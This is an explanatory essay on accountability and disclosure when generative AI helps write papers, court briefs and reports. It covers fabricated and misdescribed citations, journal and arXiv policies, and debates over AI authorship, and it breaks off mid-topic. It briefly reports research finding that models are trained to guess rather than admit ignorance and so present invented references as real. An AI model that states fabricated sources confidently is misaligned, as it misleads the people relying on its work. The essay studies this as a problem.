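# Authorship, disclosure and blame for errors in AI-assisted professional work

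## What it means to answer for work that AI helped write

Generative AI systems that produce text in response to typed requests now help write scientific papers, court briefs, consulting reports and student theses. Here, "AI-assisted work" means any work issued under a person's or organisation's name in which such a system produced or changed some of the content. The "signer" is anyone whose name or signature vouches for the work, such as an author, lawyer, consultant or student. An AI system cannot pay a fine, fail a course or lose a professional licence over an error, so journals, courts, universities and employers have had to decide who bears the consequences.

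The problem became famous in June 2023, when a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers clearly had to answer for the brief, but responsibility has been less clear in most cases since, partly because "answering for" work can mean several things.

### Credit, accountability, liability and disclosure

Credit is recognition for having done the work. A doctoral student listed first on a paper gets credit for it, which may help the student get a job.

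Accountability is the duty to explain a work, correct it and accept the consequences of its errors. If a reader reports that a table does not add up, the accountable author has to check the data, reply, and publish a correction if the reader is right.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who made no mistake. An engineering firm may have to pay for a wall that its employee miscalculated, while the employee pays nothing.

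In a disclosure, the signer states that they used AI and sometimes explains how. For example, an author might note at the end of an article that they polished the English with ChatGPT.

Co-authors can easily be accountable for a use of AI that they know nothing about. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) describes a 2024 article on wildlife disease policy whose reference list included a paper dated 2026. The lead author had asked ChatGPT to format and "update" a list that had been correct, and had not told the co-authors. The co-authors therefore could not have disclosed the use of AI, though they shared the credit for the article and, under the authorship criteria that many journals use, the accountability.

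Disclosing the use of AI is also different from verifying the work. Verification means checking that what a work says is true and that its sources exist and support it. Certification is a signed statement that someone has done this, whether or not AI was involved. A signer can disclose AI use or verify the work without doing both. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

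### How a language model produces a fabricated reference

A fabricated reference cites a paper, court case or other source that does not exist. It is a good test of who answers for what, because showing that the source does not exist takes no expert judgement. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that one in 277 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in early 2026.

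A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks for a reference, the model generates it piece by piece, choosing a likely surname, initials, year, a title typical of the field, and a journal that publishes similar titles. It doesn't look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool. If a reference appeared many times in the training text, the likely continuation is also the correct one. For a rare reference, the model can reproduce the format of a citation but few of its details, so it fills in the rest with what usually appears in similar citations.

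*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) describes a fabricated citation. When asked for papers on a technique for ranking customers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned an article that does not exist, with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal is real, two of the surnames belong to real marketing scholars, and the title resembles a real paper's. Niimi then had the model recommend 100 computer science papers and checked each by hand. Among those that existed at least in part, accuracy rose steeply with citation count, and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the pattern fits the theory.

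Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, set out that theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Anyone can turn a text generator into a judge of statements by counting a statement as valid if the generator gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the generator's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, minus correction terms that are small when false answers far outnumber true ones. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the judge can't work out an answer it hasn't seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

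It is less clear whether references belong in this class. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) singled them out as facts that models need not get wrong, since publications tend to appear in training text more than once. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on errors, and Niimi's results suggest that a handful of appearances is far from enough to prevent them.

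Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, mostly teaches it to guess instead, because the tests developers use to rank their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an equally good one that admits ignorance.

None of this shows in the finished reference. Chen, Quan and colleagues (*Where Fake Citations Are Made*, 2026) collected 108,000 references from nine open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and found no significant difference in error between eight citation styles. Author names were wrong most often, so an unexpected first author on a familiar title is a better warning than untidy formatting.

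Error rates have fallen a lot, though unevenly. In 2023, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of the references GPT-3.5 produced were fabricated, as were 18% of GPT-4's. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5, without search, for 20 references on each of 1,000 papers. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references matched a real record and 12.4% matched nothing; at high effort, the figures were 84.8% and 6.8%. Some of the unmatched references may be real but missing from the databases.

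Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, found a far wider spread among 33 models answering questions of Thai law from memory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 statute sections and invented none, while Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The worst open-weight model invented 53% of the sections it cited. Statute sections are probably an easier test than journal articles, since lawyers cite the same ones repeatedly. Even so, a signer's risk now depends heavily on which tool they use.

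### What search fixes and what it leaves

Tools connected to a search engine or database work differently. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes the usual design. The system fetches real records and labels each one, and the model drafts an answer that includes those labels. An ordinary program, which unlike the model behaves the same way every time, then checks that every label in the draft matches a fetched record, and sends the draft back if one does not. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, all of which were real works with faulty details.

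General-purpose assistants have done worse. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten search-connected products, mostly from 2025, and found that 3% to 13% of the cited web addresses had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a program for testing each address, dead links fell below 1%. Even when told to choose from a supplied set of real papers, six of the eleven models in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) sometimes cited a paper outside the set, up to 1.2% of the time.

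Search also helps only if the model uses it. In the Thai tests, one small model, Qwen3-8B, had a search tool but never called it, and invented 19% of its citations. The search index may also contain fakes. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates stub entries for works it has found only in other people's bibliographies, so a quick search can seem to confirm a paper that nobody wrote. After the *Mata* judge attached one of the invented decisions to his opinion, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly loaded its text and linked its citations.

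### Misdescribed sources

A misdescribed source is a real source cited for a claim it does not contain. Checking that the source exists does not reveal the error. In April 2026 Claude summarised a paper on poetry workshops and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper reports no research on memory and does not contain that figure. Illingworth describes the error in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), and noticed it only because the paper was Illingworth's own.

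AI tools that search now more often cite a working page that doesn't support the claim than give a broken link. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made the results worse, with GPT-5.4's score falling from 79% to 17% as the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150.

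Those figures need some discounting. The researchers' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have counted some sentences as unsupported that the citation was never meant to cover. An AI judge also did the scoring, and AI judges are worst at judging support. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight AI judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on this task, where 1 is perfect, and up to 0.91 on judging whether a source was on topic.

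People can do better, but checking takes time. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that the slowest part is finding the relevant passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), trained annotators needed about three minutes to check one claim against up to ten web pages that the researchers had already found for them.

### An invented case: the analyst's report

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A consulting firm is writing a report for a regional health authority on keeping elderly patients from returning to hospital. The firm gives its staff an AI drafting tool and has halved the time it allows for drafts. A junior analyst uses the tool to write the evidence chapter. Of the chapter's 60 references, 59 are sound. The other is to a trial that never took place, attributed to two real geriatricians and a real journal. The report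 uses this reference to support the statement that follow-up clinics cut readmissions by 12%, which is one of the five headline figures in its summary.

The analyst thinks the list looks right. A co-author, who wrote the costings, assumes the analyst has checked it. Their supervisor reads for argument and tone. An outside academic, whom the firm pays to review the report, concentrates on the methods. The firm publishes the report, which does not mention AI, and the authority pays for the clinics.

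Each of the four could have caught the error. The times below are rough estimates based on the three-minute figure above and three other sources. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a program that checks a paper's references in about 15 seconds on a laptop. In *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era*, Lechowicz reports spending about 40 minutes checking one bibliography by hand while reviewing a paper. In *FactReview* (2026), graduate students took about 96 minutes to review a paper without help.

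| Who | Possible check | Time | Would it have caught the fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Run the list through an automatic checker | Under a minute | Yes, if its database covers medicine |
| Analyst | Find the supporting passage in every source | About 3 hours | Yes, and any misdescribed source too |
| Co-author | Look up ten references at random | About 7 minutes | One chance in six |
| Supervisor | Ask to see the source behind each headline figure | About 15 minutes | Yes |
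| Outside reviewer | Look up all 60 references by hand | About 40 minutes | Yes, but the review takes some 40% longer |

Any of the four could have spared the minute needed to run the check, but none of them had been given the job. Spot checks are a natural compromise for busy people, but they are poor at finding a single fake in a long list. If the tool had cited a real trial for a 12% figure that the trial never reported, the automatic check would have passed it, and only the supervisor's fifteen-minute check or the analyst's three-hour one could have caught the error.

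In March 2026, Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported on an author who had kept doubtful references from AI-assisted drafts, intending to check some of them later, and then submitted the wrong version. She said the error was "not caught on time by me, the reviewers, or the journal".

### Two readings of a disclosure rule

Suppose the firm had required a statement of AI use in every report. Such a rule might change behaviour. Having to disclose that AI drafted the chapter might prompt the analyst to think about what AI gets wrong and run the check, or the reviewer might read the statement and look up the references. If disclosure rules work this way, we would expect most people to follow them and fabricated references to become rarer where they apply.

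Disclosure rules may only assign blame to the person who used the tool. An analyst may add the disclosure statement out of habit, or omit it for fear of the disclosure penalty, which is the loss of trust, credit or acceptance that people suffer for saying they used AI. In either case, nobody checks the work. When a reader finds a fabricated reference, the analyst is blamed for the error, and also for failing to disclose if the statement is missing. If so, the rules should hardly change the number of fabricated references, and the penalties will fall on the people who sign the work, not on the firm that shortened the deadline or the company that sold the tool.

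The readings overlap, since fear of blame is a reason to check. But for the rule to work this way, the analyst would have to feel that fear before the report went out and spend a minute checking the reference list because of it.

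## The view that whoever signs the work answers for all of it

Under the most common rule for AI-assisted work, anyone who signs a work answers for everything in it, whatever tools they used and whether or not they disclosed them. Journals took this view long before chatbots existed, and they have mostly refused to make an exception for AI.

### What journal editors require

The fullest written version comes from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow, and ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* contains four criteria for authorship. An author must meet all of them:

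1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

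Anyone who does not meet the criteria for authorship belongs in the acknowledgements. Raising money, providing general supervision of the research group or helping with the language does not make a person an author. The editors also expect authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part and to have confidence in the integrity of one another's work.

An author who accepts this accountability promises that someone will look into questions about any part of the paper, but not that every part is correct. A statistician on a cancer trial need not be able to read the biopsy slides, but if a reader doubts the diagnoses, the statistician can't reply that slides are somebody else's job.

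ICMJE excludes AI from authorship on the same ground. The editors object that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work", even though a chatbot can analyse data and draft text and so might seem to meet the criteria on contribution and drafting. They conclude that humans are responsible for any submitted material that AI helped to produce. They assume, without saying so, that someone must answer for every part of a paper. Otherwise, one could just as well conclude that nobody answers for the paragraphs the chatbot wrote. If someone must answer for those paragraphs, the only candidates are the people who chose to use the chatbot and put their names on the paper.

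In January 2026 ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section, Section V. Its opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, calls the use of AI "ubiquitous" and warns that AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is wrong. Humans are therefore "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything it helps to generate. They must also cite the appropriate sources, obtain permissions and make sure that the AI's text contains no plagiarism. *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to review and edit the output carefully and not to cite AI-generated material as a primary source, and warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct.

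The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, reached the same position in February 2023. It holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. It adds that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Outside medicine, the American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement as its own, according to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

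COPE also tells authors that they are "fully responsible" for the parts an AI tool produced and "thus liable for any breach of publication ethics", in a passage that Oklahoma State University Libraries' *publisher policies* quotes. A breach may lead to a retraction or a letter to the author's university, but no court enforces publication ethics, so "liable" is a strong word for what this report calls accountability.

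### arXiv's one-year ban

ICMJE and COPE give advice, and each journal decides how to act on it, but arXiv has set a fixed penalty. It is a free website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen submissions. Dietterich (2026), chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty in a series of posts on X on 14 May 2026. Tay points out that the announcement was not on a formal page of arXiv's own site, though Dietterich also explained the policy in an interview with *Nature*.

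The penalty applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors failed to check what a language model wrote for them. Dietterich's first example was a fabricated reference. He also listed chatbot remarks to the user that the authors had left in the text, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary, or a note that the data in a table were illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers.

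According to The Next Web, a moderator finds the evidence, the section chair confirms it, and arXiv then bans the authors for a year, on a first offence. They can appeal. After the year, Dietterich wrote, the authors must have each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. That condition removes most of the benefit of arXiv, which people use to circulate work before peer review.

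In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) a milder account of what happens after a ban. A suspended author can request reinstatement when the year ends. "In a number of cases", depending on the offence, arXiv will ask for work that has passed peer review, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Sigurðsson also said the ban enforces standards that arXiv already had. A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that get through.

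The ban covers every listed author. Dietterich's reason was that by signing a paper "each author takes full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents were generated. arXiv's rule is harsher than ICMJE's. If one of five authors pastes in a fabricated reference, ICMJE expects the other four to help correct it, while arXiv bans all five for a year.

### The case for the rule

The rule is easy to remember, and nobody has to decide how much AI help is too much or whether a grammar checker counts. Lawyers already have a similar duty for the briefs they file in court, and most people readily understand that a signature means "I stand behind this".

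A second advantage is that moderators don't need to prove how the authors used AI. AI-text detectors make mistakes, and none can show whether a well-edited paper began as a chatbot's draft. The Next Web argues that arXiv avoids this problem by penalising only failures that are provable from the text itself. A moderator who finds a reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't have to learn whether ChatGPT wrote one line of the manuscript or all of it. The ban covers only unchecked AI output, and people also garble references without AI, but an author who admitted to making up the cited paper themselves would hardly be better off.

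The best argument for this view is that authors can check their references more easily than moderators can. The person who adds a reference knows where it came from. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons (2026) copied nearly every citation in their own papers from INSPIRE, a physics database that supplies formatted citations, and finds it "a little silly" that arXiv has fabricated references at all. A moderator has to look up each reference from scratch. According to Gault (2026), arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. If moderators spent 40 minutes on each bibliography, the time Lechowicz needed for one, they would need some 27,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 170 people, and the moderators are volunteers.

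For fabricated references, this argument is weaker than it looks, because software can find many of them. Sakai and colleagues reported that their checker took 15 seconds a paper, and at that speed one laptop could process a month of submissions in a week. 4gravitons asks why arXiv doesn't automatically link every citation to a real paper and return an error when it can't. Sigurðsson answers that the tools exist, but testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of labour, and they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt. A person would also have to review whatever the software flagged.

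The argument is much stronger for misdescribed sources, because an author who has read a source can tell whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and software cannot yet do so reliably. Unfortunately, arXiv's ban is least likely to catch this kind of error, because the ban requires incontrovertible evidence, which a real paper cited for the wrong claim seldom provides.

### Can arXiv enforce it?

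Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the main practical objection in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references will reach arXiv every year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors will notice that the risk is small and keep submitting references they haven't checked.

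Recent figures support Richardson's view. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers in four large repositories, including arXiv, gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025, and finds that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Submissions also keep rising. In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

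Enforcement need not be complete to be useful. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers), welcomed the ban because research integrity has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". Dietterich says that a fairly small share of authors send in a large number of poor papers and use up much of the moderators' time. If so, banning a few of them would free a good deal of that time. But Yin found that nonexistent references are spread thinly across many papers. The ban may therefore do more to reduce the number of bad submissions than to get ordinary authors to check their bibliographies, since most of them will never meet anyone who was banned.

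On X, Justin Angel predicted that arXiv would punish unconnected researchers and spare famous ones. Minas Karamanis, a reader of 4gravitons, similarly said that a well-known professor would get an email and a second chance, while a postdoc at a lesser-known institution would get the ban. Dietterich conceded that both the detection algorithm and the moderators might be biased, and invited researchers to study them. 4gravitons replied that arXiv was targeting blunders nobody makes by accident, such as leaving a chatbot's remarks in the text, and did not plan to police style.

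That reply deals with false accusations but not with unequal exposure. Yin found that nonexistent references are especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, so even a perfectly even-handed moderator would ban a larger share of junior authors than senior ones. Whether this is unfair depends on why juniors make the error more often. If they are careless, they can stop, but if nobody taught them to check, or they have no colleagues to read a draft, a year's ban is a harsh way to learn.

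### Honest mistakes

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks the penalty is far too heavy. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), he compares a fabricated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket and not "the death penalty". Economics papers pass back and forth among several authors, and errors get in. Miller, who recently had a stroke and lost some use of one hand, can easily imagine someone pressing delete on a bad citation without the keyboard registering it. He thinks misdescribing a source is much worse, because a fabricated reference is so obviously wrong that it does the literature little harm.

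David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who investigates research misconduct, draws the opposite conclusion from how easy references are to check. He asks why anyone should believe that authors who can't be bothered to check them scrutinised their data. Dietterich likewise argues that one piece of unchecked AI output means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

A fabricated reference is firm evidence that nobody looked it up, but much weaker evidence that the authors were careless with their experiments, because quite a few careful researchers seem to leave references unchecked. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said that they paste formatted citations into their papers without checking them. This habit did no harm while the citations came from a database such as INSPIRE, and a good scientist could keep it for a whole career. It becomes dangerous when the citations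 come from a chatbot. A fabricated reference is still a good reason to inspect the rest of the paper closely.

ChatGPT spoiled the wildlife disease article's reference list while tidying it. Under arXiv's test this would be a clear case, and the lead author and every co-author would be banned for a year. Supporters of the ban can say that a single look at the new list would have prevented the problem, and opponents can say that nothing was wrong with the research. Both are right, so choosing between them means deciding whether the ban exists to identify bad scientists or to make everyone look at the list. The second purpose seems to me easier to defend, and it doesn't require believing that the authors are frauds.

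*Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a different worry from Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute. Papers are long, and a stray prompt can be left in the supplementary material of good work. If the author's later papers must then always pass peer review first, one slip amounts to a lifetime ban. Sigurðsson's later account largely resolves this worry, because the restriction typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

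Miller also predicts that fabricated references will disappear within a few years, or even months, as AI improves. The best models already produce very few. If he is right, arXiv will lose its clearest evidence, but papers will still misdescribe sources.

### Co-authors who could not have checked

Miller asked Dietterich on X what happens when a citation is in a language that one author can't read, or concerns technical material that only a colleague understands. This would be a strong objection to a penalty for misdescribed sources, but it is a weak one to a penalty for fabricated references, because an author can check whether a paper exists by searching for its title, without knowing its language or subject.

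A harder case is the co-author who never knew about the paper. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether a stranger could get him banned by putting his name on a machine-written manuscript. Sigurðsson answered that joint responsibility holds only when everyone listed has consented. Adding people without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned. Another researcher suggested that arXiv ask each co-author to confirm, which would settle the question of consent before any dispute.

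A co-author who agreed to the paper and did their own part well but did not open the bibliography falls between these cases, and has no defence under the rule. Its supporters would say this is intended, because a co-author who may lose a year has a reason to ask who checked the references.

### Papers that no one can vouch for whole

Some physics papers have thousands of authors. One group builds a detector, another writes the software and a third does the statistics, and no one understands all of the work well enough to defend it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues from such cases that if human authors often cannot answer for a whole paper, an AI's inability to do so is no reason to exclude it from authorship.

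The argument also challenges the rule for humans. ICMJE expects members of a large group to have "full confidence" in the accuracy and integrity of one another's work, but trusting a colleague falls well short of checking their work. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* acknowledges that ICMJE's criteria are "not always practical" as research grows more complex, and that papers often list "honorary" authors who don't meet them.

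arXiv has made an exception. If a member of a team of thousands posts an offending paper, Sigurðsson says, arXiv will not suspend the whole list. It will leave the team to find the member who posted without clearance and to impose the main penalty, though arXiv may suspend that person too. The exception is sensible, but it is hard to square with the principle that each author takes full responsibility for all the contents. Sigurðsson gave no number at which a team becomes large enough to qualify, and a paper with 40 authors from six disciplines has much the same problem as one with 4,000.

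One solution is to keep ICMJE's narrower idea of accountability. A detector engineer who cannot defend the statistics can still pass a reader's question to the people who can, and insist on an answer. On this reading, everyone who signs a huge paper can be accountable for all of it. But they can't each vouch for all of it, and a penalty that treats them as if they had needs some other justification, such as deterrence.

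### Authorial warrant

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, instead divides responsibility among contributors. He asks each of them to be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution, a capacity he calls authorial warrant, but nobody needs it for the whole paper. A practical test is whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating a model's output as sufficient justification. In his view, an AI model cannot hold warrant because it cannot understand or defend claims and is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

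How much this view demands of contributors depends on what they delegate. In routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, the model's output does not ordinarily affect the author's substantive judgement. In cognitive delegation, the author uses the output to decide which sources, methods or interpretations should count. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 50 papers on a topic. The delegation is routine if they assess each paper themselves and search elsewhere for what the model missed, but cognitive if they let the model's selection determine what counts as the evidence. Cognitive delegation is also permissible, provided the author evaluates the result in a way that suits the task, such as by testing code, giving a defensible reason for a choice of method, or checking every citation in a literature search against the cited source.

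Mirończuk's account fits large collaborations far better than whole-paper responsibility does. It also covers misdescribed sources, since an author who has copied a summary instead of checking the source cannot say what is in it. He suggests questioning authors live, without AI, as one way to check this, as in a thesis defence, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether such methods work or are fair.

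The weak spot is material that draws on everyone's work but belongs to no one's part in particular, such as reference lists, abstracts and combined conclusions. A team in which each person can defend their own claims may still have no one checking the bibliography. The wildlife article shows the danger, because tidying a reference list looks like a routine task to delegate. Mirończuk recommends comparing versions after a model has edited a text, which would have exposed the change, but someone has to be given that job. His account also concerns who is able to answer for a claim, and he treats warrant as only a necessary basis for responsibility, so it doesn't settle whom a journal should punish.

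### The analyst's report

Suppose the health authority discovers that the follow-up trial never took place, and the report's cover names the junior analyst and the co-author who wrote the costings. Under ICMJE's criteria, only these two are authors, because the supervisor just read the draft for argument and tone and the outside academic just reviewed it. Both authors must therefore see that someone investigates the reference, tells the authority and corrects the report, which the co-author can do without ever having read a clinical trial.

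A penalty modeled on arXiv's would bar both of them from publishing for a year. The managers who halved the drafting time could still publish, because they signed nothing. If the error had been a misdescribed source instead, the penalty would probably not apply to anyone, even though the authority would have paid for the same clinics on the same bad evidence.

Under Mirończuk's test, the analyst lacked warrant for the 12% figure, because they can defend it only by pointing to the tool's output. The co-author can defend the costings, unless they include savings calculated from a 12% fall in readmissions. In that case the co-author trusted the analyst, as collaborators have to, and the analyst had trusted the tool. Defending the costings would then have included asking where the figure came from.

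Many consulting reports carry only the firm's name, which makes the firm the signer. It then answers to the authority for the whole report, including the effects of its own deadline. Whether the firm blames an employee, and which one, is an internal matter. Blame for the same error by the same analyst therefore falls on different parties depending on whose name is on the cover, which the firm chooses before the work begins.

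## The view that AI systems should be named as authors

ICMJE and COPE do not allow AI systems to be listed as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. But a byline also records who did the work, and some researchers think that record is now often false. They would list the AI system as an author and decide separately who is responsible for errors.

### The case for naming AI

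The fullest attempt to put this into practice was Agents4Science, a one-day online meeting in October 2025. On its website, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers complain that almost all journals and conferences prohibit AI authorship. This gives researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did, so nobody can tell from published papers how much research AI is doing or where it does badly.

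Naming AI systems as authors is also a matter of fairness between people. Universities hire and promote researchers partly for the papers that list them as authors. A mathematician who publishes a chatbot's proof under their own name looks more talented than they are, and may get a job ahead of someone who proved less without help. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, notes that researchers already ask AI to raise objections to their arguments and then to answer those objections. A person who did that would earn co-authorship at some reputable journals.

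The acknowledgements could give the same information, but fewer people would see it there, because databases, CVs and citations list the authors and leave out the acknowledgements.

### Levy's argument about answerability

Levy interprets COPE as requiring answerability, which means being in a position to assert a paper's conclusions and to stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. He agrees that AI systems lack it, but argues that many human co-authors do too. A data analyst may not understand much of the hypothesis, and a doctor at one site of a large trial may have nothing useful to say about the rest of it. Some scientific models have developed over so many years that nobody can reconstruct how, so nobody can fully answer for results that depend on them. Journals accept researchers in all these positions as authors, so lacking answerability cannot be enough to exclude AI.

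ICMJE's defenders could adopt the narrow reading of accountability, which only requires an author to see that questions get investigated. Levy finds this too undemanding, since a research coordinator with no part in the science could do it. His objection is weak, because the coordinator would still fail ICMJE's first two criteria. But an AI agent could now do much of what the narrow reading requires, such as replying to a reader's email, rerunning the analysis and drafting a correction. An editor who adopts this reading therefore needs a different reason to exclude AI, such as that an AI loses nothing if it breaks a promise.

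Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a criterion and list whoever made a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems should already be authors. They could enforce ICMJE's criteria strictly, which would exclude AI and a great many people. Those people might get a lesser status that he calls "authorship-lite", and much large collaborative research would have no authors. Or journals could ask each contributor to answer only for their own contribution, which would disturb current practice least.

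AI systems can qualify as authors only if authorship does not require accountability. Levy thinks AI would fail even the local test, which requires authors to take responsibility for their own part of a paper. Mirończuk's authorial warrant is a more developed version of that test. So Levy's argument defeats COPE's reason for banning AI authors, but a journal can keep the ban by giving a different reason.

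### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, start from an old difference between praise and blame. People can deserve blame for harm they never intended if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit only if they put in effort, showed talent or made some sacrifice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text with little work of their own therefore deserves little credit if it is good, but full blame if it is careless and hurts someone. As AI does more of the work, Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", where useful things get done but no person can claim them as an achievement.

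Supervisors have always worked under a similar split between credit and blame. When an associate drafts a brilliant brief, the partner who signs it gets little credit for the prose, but if the brief cites a case that does not exist, the partner is at fault for signing without checking. The split is less unfair than it sounds, because writing and checking are separate acts. A partner who checks well deserves credit for that, and so does a researcher who catches a chatbot's mistake.

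The comparison fails in two ways. Unlike an associate who invents a case, a chatbot takes no share of the blame, which leaves more for the person who used it. Supervision also requires time and authority. The consulting firm in the hypothetical example chose the tool, halved the drafting time and kept the savings. If the firm then blames the analyst for the made-up trial, the analyst can fairly object that the firm took away much of the time for checking.

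Naming the tool as an author would make the credit more accurate, but the same people would still be to blame for errors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think journals should instead treat a language model like a person who meets only some of ICMJE's authorship criteria, and name it in the acknowledgements rather than the byline. They followed their own advice by describing in an appendix how ChatGPT had helped them brainstorm.

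### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science required the AI to be the primary contributor, comparable to the sole first author of an ordinary paper, and to do the coding, figures and writing. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, and the organisers asked them to document their contributions.

The organisers published their findings in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed each of the other 253, human experts read the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors had to estimate the AI's share of the work at each of four stages, from hypothesis to manuscript. The AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9%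 of accepted papers. People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design than to the analysis and writing. Although self-reported, these estimates support the argument from accuracy, since ordinary journals collect nothing so detailed.

The organisers' software searched the web for each cited work and found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers, or 56%. Some of those works may exist in places the software missed, and models have improved since. Still, the authors noticed problems with the references, and one team wrote that cleaning them up had taken substantial human oversight.

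No particular person had to answer for these errors. The software posted a notice of concern on the paper's public review page. When asked what would happen if an AI author made a mistake and the AI reviewers missed it, the organisers replied that such errors would be instructive and that the community should point them out. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it would not help a health authority that had paid for clinics. In their report, which has five authors, all human, Bianchi and colleagues concluded that fabricated references require "careful checking by human co-authors", which gives the job to people who were advisers under the rules.

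### A proof whose main ideas came from AI

Most of the conference's submissions were weak, so few people would have wanted credit for them. The question is harder when the AI's work is excellent. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the smallest total length of links, as when joining a group of towns with the least cable. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without randomness was very slightly slower, and closing that gap had been a major open problem for decades.

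The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the paper's statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

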